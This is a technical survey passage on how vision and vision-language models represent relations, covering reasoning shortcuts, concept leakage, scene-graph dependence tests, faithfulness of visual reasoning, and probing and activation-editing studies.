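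A single network usually can't express this uncertainty, because many designs treat the concepts as independent. Suppose the network detects a reason to stop and gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$, so the rule gives "go" that same probability. Training penalizes this error, and the network can avoid the penalty by becoming confident in one of the two concepts, even if it is the wrong one.

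Takemura and Inoue propose changing how the network connects to the rules, so that each output corresponds to exactly one logical statement. They report that this significantly reduces shortcuts, but they tested it only on variants of the handwritten digit tasks.

### Concept labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models could greatly reduce the work of labelling concepts. They have learned from huge numbers of captioned images, so they already link the word "pedestrian" to pictures of pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues expect this training to separate simple concepts such as colours and shapes, since captions often mention them. Even imperfect labels could rule out a complete swap of pedestrians and red lights, because a network that swapped them would contradict most of the labels.

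But a network trained on these labels can also learn the VLM's mistakes. Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which VLMs failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Systematic errors are the most harmful, because the network learns a consistent wrong meaning from them. For example, a network trained on labels from the VLM that Pandey and colleagues tested would probably label many dining tables "SideTable" too.

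Relation labels are likely to be less reliable than object labels. In Imran and Lee's tests, only about half of BLIP-2's spatial relations were correct, and labels of that quality would be weak evidence that left and right had not been swapped. Even with a newer model, someone would have to check a sample of the labels against the images.

The problem remains when a language model also writes the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe a finding that models prompted to produce both concepts and a program sometimes create poorly grounded symbols and still reach high accuracy.

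### When the final step is learned too

So far, the rule has been fixed, but most concept bottlenecks learn this final step from data, so the concepts and the rule can be wrong together. Marconato and colleagues call this a *joint reasoning shortcut* and say that such shortcuts can vastly outnumber those possible with a fixed rule.

Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct rule either. Suppose a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and it correctly recognizes each digit as odd (1) or even (0). If the training data never contain an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can learn to subtract the second value from the first:

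| First digit | Second digit | Correct answer | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| even (0) | even (0) | 0 | 0 |
| odd (1) | odd (1) | 0 | 0 |
| odd (1) | even (0) | 1 | 1 |
| even (0) | odd (1), not in training | 1 | −1 |

The learned rule fits all the training data but fails on the combination missing from it. Labelling more digits as odd or even wouldn't help, because the model already recognizes them. Someone would have to read the rule or test it on that combination.

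### Concept leakage

Even a correct concept can leak information that its name doesn't cover. Most concept bottlenecks pass on graded scores, such as 0.8, instead of a yes or no. The final step can learn to use small differences between these scores, and training the network on the final decision can lead it to store extra information in them.

Imagine a classifier that decides whether a person is riding a horse, using the single concept "person on horse". The network scores this concept 0.95 when the person is sitting on the horse and 0.8 when an acrobat is standing on its back. The final step has learned to output "riding" only for scores above 0.9. The concept is correct in both cases, since both people are on the horse, but the decision depends on their posture, which is not part of the concept's name.

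Leakage makes corrections unreliable. A user who sees the score of 0.8 for the acrobat may set it to 1, because the person is clearly on the horse. This correction is accurate, but it wrongly changes the output from "not riding" to "riding". The usual measure of concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because it rounds both scores to "yes".

Designers can prevent this kind of leakage by rounding the scores before they reach the final step. The classifier then can't distinguish the rider from the acrobat unless someone adds a concept such as "sitting on horse". If rounding lowers accuracy, part of the earlier accuracy may have come from information that the named concepts don't describe. Even rounded scores can carry hidden information. For example, the network could mark the unrelated concept "outdoors" as present for every acrobat. Comparing the concepts with human labels would reveal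 this, because "outdoors" would often be false.

Rounding the scores also discards real uncertainty, which systems that answer questions about photographs need when detections are doubtful. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.8 whether the network is unsure that the person is on the horse or the number encodes how the person is standing.

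## Whether the answer depends on the graph

Even a correct graph, with symbols that match their names, may have no effect on the answer. The risk is greatest when a vision-language model (VLM) receives both an image and a graph, because it can answer from the image alone. A VLM can ignore part of its prompt, whereas TbD-net's modules can't bypass their attention masks. Accuracy doesn't show whether the VLM used the graph, so a tester has to change the graph and see whether the answer changes.

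### Graphs in the prompt

The simplest way to give a VLM a scene graph is to have it write one first. Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models*, did this with two prompts and no extra training. In the first, they give the model the image and the question and ask for a JSON graph of the relevant objects, attributes and relations. In the second, they give it the image, the graph and the question, and tell it to use both the image and the graph as context.

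The table compares this method with asking the question alone and with using the prompt "Let's think step by step". SEEDBench has general questions about images, and WHOOPS! has questions about images that defy common sense. In Winoground, the model must match two images with two captions that differ by a swap of objects or relations.

| Model and test | Question only | Step by step | With scene graph |
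|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, SEEDBench | 68.2% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, WHOOPS! | 47.3% | 46.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4V, SEEDBench | 69.1% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4V, Winoground | 33.5% | 41.0% | 43.3% |

The graph helped in all four cases. But the VLM generated the graph from the same image it was asked about, so the gain may come from the relations in the graph or simply from describing the image before answering. Mitra and colleagues checked this by replacing the graph with an ordinary caption. On seven types of SEEDBench question, LLaVA scored 69.9% with neither, 70.7% with a caption and 72.1% with a graph. On questions about spatial relations, where a graph should be most useful, it scored slightly higher with the caption (55.3%) than with the graph (54.5%). These scores don't show whether the VLM would have answered differently if its graph had contained "laptop, on, books"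 instead of "books, on, laptop".

In *Dive into the Scene*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately limit the graph's role in SceneDiver, their system for helping robots find the objects that matter for a task. OvSGTR, the open-vocabulary detector, produces a graph, and the VLM uses it to choose which parts of the image to examine more closely. The paper calls the VLM the "single source of truth" and the graph a guide. If the two disagree, the VLM can reject an object or search nearby for another one.

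SceneDiver then darkens and blurs everything outside the chosen boxes, and the VLM makes its decision from the altered image:

$$I_{\text{dim}} = I\,\big(\beta + (1-\beta)s\big), \qquad I_{\text{out}} = s\,I_{\text{dim}} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{blur}(I_{\text{dim}})$$

Here $s$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and $\beta$ sets how dark the background becomes. Pixels inside the boxes stay the same. The altered image shows which regions the VLM kept, but not which relations led it to keep them.

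In room navigation tasks with six VLMs, SceneDiver raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points on average. Giving the VLMs the graph as text, without the rest of the method, raised it by only 1.5 points. When Xiao and colleagues deleted 10% to 50% of the graph's nodes, the VLM recovered over 96% of the missing objects by searching the image. This recovery makes the robot more reliable, but it also makes the graph a poor record of what the decision was based on, because the VLM may have used a chair that isn't in the graph.

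### Quality, access and dependence

Garg and colleagues distinguish three properties that accuracy doesn't separate. *Quality* is whether the graph contains the necessary facts, *access* is whether those facts reach the model, and *dependence* is whether the answers change when the facts do. Suppose a robot's graph correctly places a bed in the bedroom. If the program that writes the prompt leaves out that fact, the VLM has no access to it. If the VLM receives the fact but would have guessed "bedroom" without it, the answer doesn't depend on the fact.

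They tested this with 800 multiple-choice questions about 200 simulated walks, and blanked the image at answer time. 291 are *route questions*, which are about the order in which objects appeared, whether an object was no longer in view at the end, or how many rooms the robot visited. The other 509 are *set questions* about what was where.

The researchers fine-tuned the same VLM, MomaGraph-R1, with several kinds of memory:

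- **Text.** The prompt lists the rooms, the objects in each room, the frames in which they appeared and some of their relations.
- **Standard graph encoder.** A graph neural network computes a vector for each node, which represents a room or a type of object. The system averages these vectors and adds the result to every position in the VLM's input. The VLM can also use the separate vectors, but only after its last layer.
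- **One token per node.** Each node's vector gets its own position in the prompt, as if it were a word.

| Memory | Accuracy | Gain on route questions | Gain on set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | | |
| Standard graph encoder | 65.9% | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| One token per node | 67.1% | 8.3 | −1.1 |
| Text | 75.9% | 30.1 | 0.2 |
| Text and one token per node | 76.9% | 31.4 | 1.0 |
| Text from perfect graphs | 83.4% | 38.3 | 7.4 |

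The standard encoder scored 1.6 points higher overall than a no-memory model trained with the same random seed, a difference within the margin of error. (The 64.8% in the table is an average over two seeds.) Text helped much more, but almost entirely on route questions. On set questions, the model without memory already scored 70.5%, probably because it had learned what is usual in these houses.

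Averaging is one possible reason why the standard encoder helped so little. Suppose each node's vector were simply the sum of a vector for the object's name and a vector for the time it first appeared. A walk where the sink appears at time $t_1$ and the houseplant at $t_2$ would then have the same average as a walk with the reverse order:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{sink} + t_1) + (\text{plant} + t_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{sink} + t_2) + (\text{plant} + t_1)\big]$$

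The real encoder is more complicated, but Garg and colleagues confirmed that the separate vectors still contained the order. They trained a simple classifier to tell from two nodes' vectors which object had appeared first. It scored 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The VLM's poor results therefore can't be due to the encoder discarding the order. Garg and colleagues trained the averaged input and the late connection together, so they can't tell which of the two caused the poor results.

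### Swapping the graph

Garg and colleagues measured dependence by swapping graphs between walks. If $g_i$ is the right graph for question $i$, $g'_i$ the graph from another walk, $q_i$ the question and $a_i$ the correct answer, the accuracy lost is

$$\text{swap cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[f(g_i, q_i) = a_i\big] - \mathbf{1}\big[f(g'_i, q_i) = a_i\big]\Big)$$

Swapping the graph for another has an advantage over deleting it, because the model still receives a graph in the usual format. If the model benefited only from having some graph in its input, the swap would not lower its performance.

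The researchers also evaluated each model twice without changing anything, because small differences in computation can change close answers. The table shows the results of both kinds of test for the models with one token per node. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model's memory | What changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy lost | Lost on route questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
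| Graph only | Graph | 50 | 33 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Graph only | Nothing | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | – |
| Text and graph | Graph | 7 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Text and graph | Text | 167 | 36 | 16.4 | 41.9 |
| Text and graph | Nothing | 3 | 6 | −0.4 | – |

The model with only the graph did depend on it, mainly to count rooms. When it was given another walk's graph, its accuracy on room-counting questions fell from 66.4% to 47.4%. On questions about the order of objects, it scored 54.8% with the correct graph and 56.2% with the other walk's graph, so a person who checked when the sink first appeared in the graph would have been checking a fact the model didn't use.

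When the text also contained the same facts, swapping the graph had about as little effect as re-running the model. Swapping the text changed 203 answers and left the model less accurate than one with no memory. On set questions, though, even swapping the text lowered the score by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

The model came to rely more on the text during training. Swapping the text lowered the score by 12 points halfway through training and by 16.4 points at the end, while swapping the graph lowered it by 0.25 points both times. Garg and colleagues suggest that the text alone was enough to answer the training questions, so the model could do well without learning to use the graph. Training with the text sometimes removed would test this explanation, but they haven't trained a model that way yet.

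These results cover one VLM, one simulated benchmark and one random assignment of graphs to walks. The swap test can also miss a model's dependence on the graph. If both walks went through three rooms, a model that relies completely on the graph will still give the right number after the swap. Some replacement graphs may come from the same house, which makes them more similar to the originals. Accuracy with one token per node was only 1.3 points higher than with the standard encoder, which is within the margin of error, so the swap test is better evidence than accuracy that the model used those tokens.

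### Whether language models can read a graph

A model might also fail to use a graph because it can't interpret one. *LLM Meets Scene Graph* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 11 language models with the benchmark TSG-Bench. Its graphs describe sequences of actions, such as picking up an object with one hand and putting it down somewhere else. The models had to choose the right description of a graph, answer questions that required following several triplets, and write graphs from descriptions. The first two columns show accuracy and the last two show F1.

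| | Choosing a description | Answering questions | Writing a graph, one action | Writing graphs, several actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 75.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.4% | 90.6% | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 84.8% | 59.2% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.1% | 58.2% | 13.1% | 11.7% |

The best models read the graphs about as well as people, although the human scores come from only 30 examples. All these models are from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Difficulty reading text graphs is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a large model ignores one. But even when given the correct graphs, GPT-4o answered 15% of the questions incorrectly, so checking every triplet doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the graph.

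The models in this test had no images, so their scores measure how well they use a graph when it is their only source of information about the scene. They may use it much less when they also have a photograph.

### Training on altered graphs

*SceneAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses incorrect graphs to train VLMs to reason from what is in the image. GPT-4o writes a scene graph for an image and a question, and the VLM writes its reasoning based on that graph. A program then alters the graph by swapping a subject and an object, replacing an element, deleting one or adding an irrelevant one. The VLM uses the altered graph to write a second line of reasoning, which may sound plausible but doesn't fit the image.

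Training makes the first line of reasoning, $\tau^+$, more probable relative to the second, $\tau^-$, by minimizing

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau^+)}{\pi_0(\tau^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(\tau^-)}{\pi_0(\tau^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The function $\sigma$ maps the expression in brackets to a number between 0 and 1.

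The table separates the effect of the altered graphs from that of fine-tuning on correct reasoning alone. HallusionBench tests whether visual illusions or prior expectations lead models to wrong answers, and GQA contains questions about objects and relations in photographs.

| Model and test | Original | Correct reasoning only | With altered graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, HallusionBench | 34.3% | 53.3% | 58.3% |
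| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, HallusionBench | 57.3% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 69.4% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GQA | 71.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Fine-tuning on correct reasoning produced 19 of the 24 points that Wang and colleagues highlight as the smallest model's gain on HallusionBench. Across the five models they tested, the altered graphs added 2.5 to 7.5 points on HallusionBench and at most 0.4 on GQA.

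The way they select altered graphs may partly explain the small effect on GQA. They keep a graph only if its overlap with the original is between 0.3 and 0.7:

$$J = \frac{|U^- \cap U^+|}{|U^- \cup U^+|}$$

$U^+$ and $U^-$ contain the attributes and the pairs of related objects in the original and altered graphs, but not the predicates. Changing only "on" to "holding" therefore leaves the overlap at 1, and the formula as printed would exclude the altered graph. It would also exclude many graphs with a single reversed relation. If a graph has ten attributes and pairs in total, reversing one pair leaves nine shared items out of eleven distinct items across the two graphs, an overlap of 0.82. The model may therefore have had few chances to learn from small errors in relations.

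These accuracy scores don't show whether the trained models' answers depend on their reasoning. A model could learn to write more accurate reasoning and, separately, to give better answers. To find out, a tester would have to change a step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

### What written reasoning leaves out

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) describes such a test on VLMs that combine text with visual evidence in their reasoning. Changing the text significantly affected their answers, but changing the visual evidence had almost no effect. The paper attributes this to training that rewarded the models for including visual evidence whether or not it was correct. A user who inspected only the visual evidence would have learned little about why the model gave its answer.

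A model can also misdescribe the image in its reasoning and still answer correctly. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates the reasoning steps that describe the image from those that draw conclusions. Other VLMs judge whether each description fits the image, and the original model rewrites those that don't. This reduced the share of false descriptions, and Uppaal and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved rather than improved, which suggests that many of the false descriptions had little influence on the answers.

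The reasoning may also omit something that influenced the answer, such as a relation. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which VLMs rarely mentioned biases caused by the image, compared with those caused by explicit text.

The order of the explanation and the answer also matters, because an explanation written after the answer can't have affected it. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), the VLM first writes an explanation that should mention only relevant objects, then answers with the explanation still in its context. This order allows the explanation to affect the answer but doesn't ensure that it does.

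### Testing a system for dependence

A tester who can change the inputs to a system doesn't need access to its internal numbers. The following procedure extends the swap test to single relations and to systems that also receive an image:

1. Run the unchanged system twice on the same questions and count how many answers change. In the test by Garg and colleagues, between 1.1% and 1.5% did.
2. Give each question the graph of another image and count again. Choose graphs that imply a different answer, so that a system that follows the wrong graph has to change its answer.
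3. Restore the right graph and edit one relevant edge. For the question "Which side of the plate is the cup on?", change "cup, left of, plate" to "cup, right of, plate" and check whether the answer changes to "right". Then restore that edge and change an unrelated one, such as "lamp, on, shelf", which should have no effect.
4. Repeat the first three steps with a blank image.
5. Remove the graph as well, to find out how many questions the system can answer from their wording alone.

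Tallying each type of question separately is best, because a system may use the graph to count rooms but not to put objects in order. If the system gives probabilities for its answers, comparing them can reveal effects too small to change an answer.

Here are invented results for 200 questions about left and right:

| What changed | Answers changed, image present | Answers changed, image blank |
|---|---|---|
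| Nothing (re-run) | 3 | 3 |
| Whole graph | 9 | 171 |
| Relevant edge | 7 | 164 |
| Unrelated edge | 4 | 5 |

With a blank image, editing the relevant edge changed 164 answers, so the system can use the graph. With the image present, the same edit changed only 7, and at least some of those changes are probably noise. The system answers mainly from the image when the image is present, so showing users "cup, left of, plate" as the reason for its answer would be misleading, even when the cup is on the left.

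## Relations inside end-to-end networks, and attempts to read them

If a VLM answers questions about left and right correctly while ignoring its scene graph, it must get the positions from the image, and its internal activations must encode them in some form. Researchers can therefore search those activations for relations without changing the network. So far they have found mostly simple ones, such as "same" and "left of". In some networks they can also change the answer predictably by altering the activations, which is much stronger evidence that the network uses a relation than finding it encoded there.

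### Networks that compare pairs without naming the relation

Some networks have a built-in step for relations but no words for them. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, introduced the best-known example, the Relation Network. It computes an answer $a$ from a set of object vectors $o_i$ and a question $q$:

$$a = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

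Here $g$ is a small neural network that processes every pair of objects, and $f$ is another that turns the sum of the results into an answer. On CLEVR, this network scored 95.5%, above both the human score and the 68.5% of the best earlier model trained only on images and questions. On a simpler dataset of coloured squares and circles, it correctly answered over 94% of relational questions, such as which shape is farthest from the grey object. An ordinary network without the pairwise step reached 63%.

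A person can't read the output of $g$ as a relation, although Santoro and colleagues call it one. First, the objects are only cells of a grid. Four layers each halve the width and height of a 128 by 128 image, leaving 8 by 8 cells, and a cell may contain background, a texture or parts of several objects. With 64 cells, $g$ processes 4,096 pairs, including each cell paired with itself, and few of them correspond to two whole objects.

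The second problem is that $g$ returns 256 unlabelled numbers for each pair. Training rewards only the final answer, so the numbers only have to be usable by $f$. Reordering them and adjusting $f$ to match would give the same answers. An analyst could leave one pair out of the sum and check whether the answer changes, but this would only show that those two places mattered, without identifying the relation between them.

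Better objects don't solve the second problem. When Santoro and colleagues replaced the image with a table of each object's position, colour, shape, material and size, the network scored 96.4%. Its inputs were then readable, but the outputs of $g$ still had no names. The success on CLEVR may also not carry over to photographs. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) raises this doubt and notes that a CLEVR object contains less than 7 bits of relevant information. (An object's four properties allow only 96 combinations.)

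### The relational bottleneck

A *relational bottleneck* restricts what the later part of a network receives. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, define it as any mechanism that passes on only relations between objects and withholds the objects' own features. If the objects are $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the later part receives

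$$R = \{r(x_i, x_j)\}_{i \neq j}, \qquad r(x_i, x_j) = \langle \phi(x_i), \psi(x_j) \rangle$$

The encoders $\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned networks that each turn an object into a vector, and the inner product of the two vectors is a single number. If the encoders are the same, this number measures similarity. Different encoders allow relations with a direction, such as "larger than".

Ideally, a row of pictures showing a dog, a cat and the same dog gives 1 for the first and third pictures and 0 for every other pair. So does a row showing a plane, a car and the same plane. The later part of the network can't distinguish the two rows, so whatever it learns about this pattern from animals also applies to vehicles. Webb and colleagues describe a test with 100 possible objects, 95 of which were absent from training. Of the networks compared, only one with a relational bottleneck generalized well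 to the new objects. The Relation Network, which passes object features through $g$, did not.

The bottleneck reduces each pair to one similarity score. A person can see which pairs the network scored as similar, change a score and rerun the rest of the network. But they can't tell from the score whether the similarity concerns shape, colour or something else, because $\phi$ and $\psi$ are opaque.

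The restriction to relations can also fail when the encoders differ. Suppose $\phi(x_i)$ measures how red an object is and $\psi(x_j)$ is always 1. Their product is then the redness of $x_i$, which isn't a relation. Webb and colleagues point out that inner products can approximate any function of two objects, including functions that ignore one of them, so, as with concept leakage, the design alone doesn't guarantee what the numbers mean.

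### How vision transformers compare objects

Most current networks have no such built-in step. A *vision transformer* divides the image into small square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information between patches.

Researchers can search these vectors with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from an internal vector $h$, often with a linear formula such as $\hat{y} = Wh + b$. If the probe succeeds on new images, $h$ contains the information, although the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers replace or alter $h$ during the computation. If the output changes as predicted, $h$ influences it.

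*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) used a probe that transforms the vectors of two image patches and compares the results to decide whether the patches belong to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, a transformer trained on images without labels, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". The same-object signal was weak in MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that the signal also fades as the patches get farther apart, even when the object's size stays fixed, so such a probe could split a long bench into several objects.

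A failed probe is also hard to interpret. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), claims that CLIP doesn't reliably connect attributes to objects come mainly from linear probes, which may miss information stored in a more complicated form.

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, went further and tested what transformers use to compare objects. They fine-tuned several transformers on two tasks. In the easier task, the model decides whether two objects in an image have the same colour and shape. In the harder one, the image contains two pairs of objects. The model judges whether each pair matches, then decides whether the two judgements agree, so two mismatched pairs count as "same". The transformers pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 scored at least 97% on both tasks.

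The CLIP model's attention heads worked in two stages. In the early layers, they mostly passed information between patches of the same object. Around layers 5 and 6, they began to pass it between the two objects being compared. In the harder task, they then passed it between the two pairs of objects.

Lepori and colleagues then altered the vectors. In the early layers, they could transfer an object's colour from another image without changing its shape, and the model's decision changed accordingly. They found the part of the vector to change through a search that rewards successful transfers, so they also ran a control experiment, which supported their interpretation.

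For the harder task, they trained a probe to read whether a pair was "same" or "different", then added the probe's direction for "different" to the vectors of a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the model act as if the pair didn't match. In deeper layers the probe was just as accurate, but adding the direction no longer worked reliably. The deeper layers would have seemed equally good places to read the relation if judged only by the probe's accuracy.

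The comparison was only partly abstract, since it still worked when the researchers replaced colours or shapes with sums of familiar ones, but not with random vectors. Not every transformer developed the two stages. One that started from random weights scored 50.1% on the harder task, no better than guessing. Adding two training objectives, one to encourage separate codes for colour and shape and one to encourage attention in the right order, raised the score to 94.1%. With only one of these objectives, it stayed below 55%.

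### How vision-language models connect objects, properties and positions

A VLM has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape, and which object is where. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied this in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave the model an image of several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, and had it describe the remaining one. The model's vectors first encoded where the remaining shape was, with a peak around layer 19, and only later its colour and shape. The model seems to use position like an address to look up the other properties.

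To test this, they altered the *keys* of the image patches, the vectors that determine which patches an attention head reads from. If $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the average keys of the objects at positions A and B, the typical difference between the positions over many images $x$ is

$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}_x[k_B - k_A]$$

They added $D_{A \to B}$ to the keys at A and subtracted it from those at B. The model then gave the colour of the shape at B when asked for the colour of the shape at A. When they made this change in layers 21 to 28, success scores ranged from 93% to 99% across pairs of positions. Scores were much lower in earlier layers.

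The same account explains some of the model's mistakes. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% when the objects had distinct colours and shapes. When objects shared these features, accuracy fell to 89% and the code for position was weaker. Inserting a clearer position vector raised accuracy from 89% to 94%. With 16 objects, the same change raised it from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% for distinct objects. About half of the loss therefore remains unexplained. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) found a related problem in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

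Assouel and colleagues tested one model on artificial images. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, examined 11 VLMs and looked for positions in the words of the question. They placed each object at 16 points of a grid and recorded the vector $\phi(o; i, j)$ for the object's name. Subtracting the object's average over all points removes most of what is specific to, say, dogs. Averaging the remainder over $N$ objects gives a *spatial ID* for each point:

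$$\Delta(i, j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\big[\phi(o; i, j) - \bar{\phi}(o)\big]$$

Kang and colleagues then altered spatial IDs while the models answered questions about real photographs, such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. Shifting the representation of an object's word towards the opposite side reversed the model's preference in about 64% of cases for the median model. Random vectors of the same size did so in 29.5% of cases, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the network in any way. They say that spatial IDs may be only one part of a more complex system.

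Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, traced the positions back to the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. They tested five VLMs on questions about three objects in a row, such as what colour the square left of the green one is. Linear probes identified an object's place in the row almost perfectly from its patches. Unexpectedly, the same probes also gave the right place for patches of empty background in line with the object.

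When the researchers swapped only the patches that showed the left and right squares, the model's answer didn't reliably change, but when they also swapped the surrounding strips of background patches, it named the square on the opposite side. An analyst who tested only the squares would have wrongly concluded that the vision encoder's code for position had little effect.

When the researchers removed this code, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above guessing, because the language model built its own code for order in its middle layers. A test that removes one source of a relation can therefore underestimate how much the model normally depends on that source. The middle layers' role fits with the results of Kang and colleagues, who found that image patches influenced the answer in early layers, while the words for the objects influenced it only in the middle ones.

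Cui and colleagues also strengthened the representation of position in all image patches while two smaller VLMs answered questions about everyday photographs. As a control, they added random directions instead.

| What they added | Gemma-3-4B accuracy | Qwen2-VL-2B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 60% |
| Random directions | 57% | 65% |
| Position directions | 72% | 82% |

They chose the strength separately for each question, which may inflate these gains, but they report that the gains persist when they choose it on separate data. The method corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen's.

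### CoReX and the rule about teapots

These studies look for one kind of relation at a time. CoReX instead searches for a rule that reproduces a network's decisions. Finzel and colleagues apply it to convolutional networks. For the network that separates teapots from vases, it works as follows:

1. For each image, CoReX calculates how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to the decision, and keeps the filters above a threshold. Each of these counts as a concept.
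2. It traces each concept's contribution back to the pixels and draws an outline around the region.
3. A program compares the outlines and records relations such as "right of", "above" or "overlaps".
4. A rule learner called Aleph searches for rules that fit the images the network classified as teapots and exclude those it classified as vases.

The concepts start out as numbered filters. A person can name one by looking at the images in which it contributed most, for example "spout" or "handle". One resulting rule is

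```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

The rule classifies image A as a teapot if the spout is right of the handle and both concepts contributed positively to the decision. If CoReX finds a spout at the right edge of a pot and a handle at the left edge, the program records `right_of` for the two, and the rule applies. If either concept falls below the relevance threshold, the rule can't apply, even if the part is clearly visible. For one teapot photographed near a tree, the spout wasn't among the most relevant concepts, so the rules failed to identify the teapot even though the network had recognized it.

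Finzel and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of images for which the rules and the network agree:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \delta(\hat{y}_d, e_d)$$

$D$ is the set of images, $\hat{y}_d$ is the network's output for image $d$, $e_d$ is the output of the rules, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. For teapots and vases, the rules matched the network's output on all but one of 331 images, a fidelity of 99.7%. But Aleph had learned the rules from these same images, so the figure doesn't show how well the rules would predict the network's output for new ones.

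Agreement also doesn't show that the network uses the concepts in the rules. Finzel and colleagues tested whether it does by switching off filters, first the irrelevant ones and then also those that appeared in the rules. The table shows the network's F1 after each step. The faces task is to tell normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places.

| Images | Fidelity | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters also off |
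|---|---|---|---|
| Teapots and vases | 99.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faces, training images | 98.6% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Faces, test images | 99.8% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Healthy and cancerous tissue, test images | 99.8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For faces, the network clearly needed the concepts in the rules. For teapots, it classified every image correctly without them, so the spout and handle filters weren't necessary for its decisions, despite the rule's nearly perfect fidelity. The teapot rule is better understood as a description of the network's outputs than as an explanation of what caused them, although Finzel and colleagues consider the results as a whole strong support for their method.

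Switching off a filter also removes the whole concept, including its position, so it doesn't test the relation separately. Mirroring the photograph and checking whether the output changes would be a more direct test. The output changed for only one of the two imaginary teapot classifiers.

Another approach takes the relations from outside the network. Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo, in *Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (2024), identified which concepts a network's filters respond to and looked up possible relations between them in a database of common knowledge. They counted a relation as probably learned if both concepts were among the ten most active in images that showed it. Only 2% to 9% of the candidate relations passed. Passing the test shows only that the network responds to, for example, a bicycle and a wheel in the same image, not that it represents the wheel as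 part of the bicycle. The test also doesn't involve changing anything inside the network to see whether the output depends on the relation.

### Comparison with human perception

Networks that represent relations explicitly might also process them more as people do. Lu, Jog and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Relation Detection in Humans and Deep Learning Models*. Participants saw two images of the same objects in different arrangements, one after the other, and then had to say which had come first. They did better than chance even when each image appeared for only 40 milliseconds.

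The researchers used four models to compute how similar the two images were, then correlated the results with human performance. A relation detector with an open vocabulary of objects correlated most strongly, at $r = 0.38$. Two ordinary vision networks without explicit relations also correlated somewhat, while a relation detector with a fixed vocabulary did not account for human performance.

Explicit relations were therefore not enough to make a model resemble people. The best correlation corresponds to only about 14% of the variation in human performance ($0.38^2$). There were only four models, and they differed in more than their vocabularies, so it is hard to tell what caused the differences in their results. The study also measured similarity to people, not whether people could read or correct a model's relations.

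### Reading a network or building a graph

Probes and CoReX leave the network unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, whereas classifiers trained from the start to be readable can base their decisions only on what their concepts can express. Altering internal vectors also directly tests whether the network's output depends on them.

But researchers find only the relations they look for. Lepori and colleagues looked for "same" and "different", and the VLM studies looked mainly for positions. CoReX can combine relations into rules, but only relations from a list its designers chose, which covers position, overlap and distance. "Holding" isn't on the list, so no rule can contain it, even if the network distinguishes a held cup from one beside a hand. None of these methods produces anything like the five triplets for the bench photograph.

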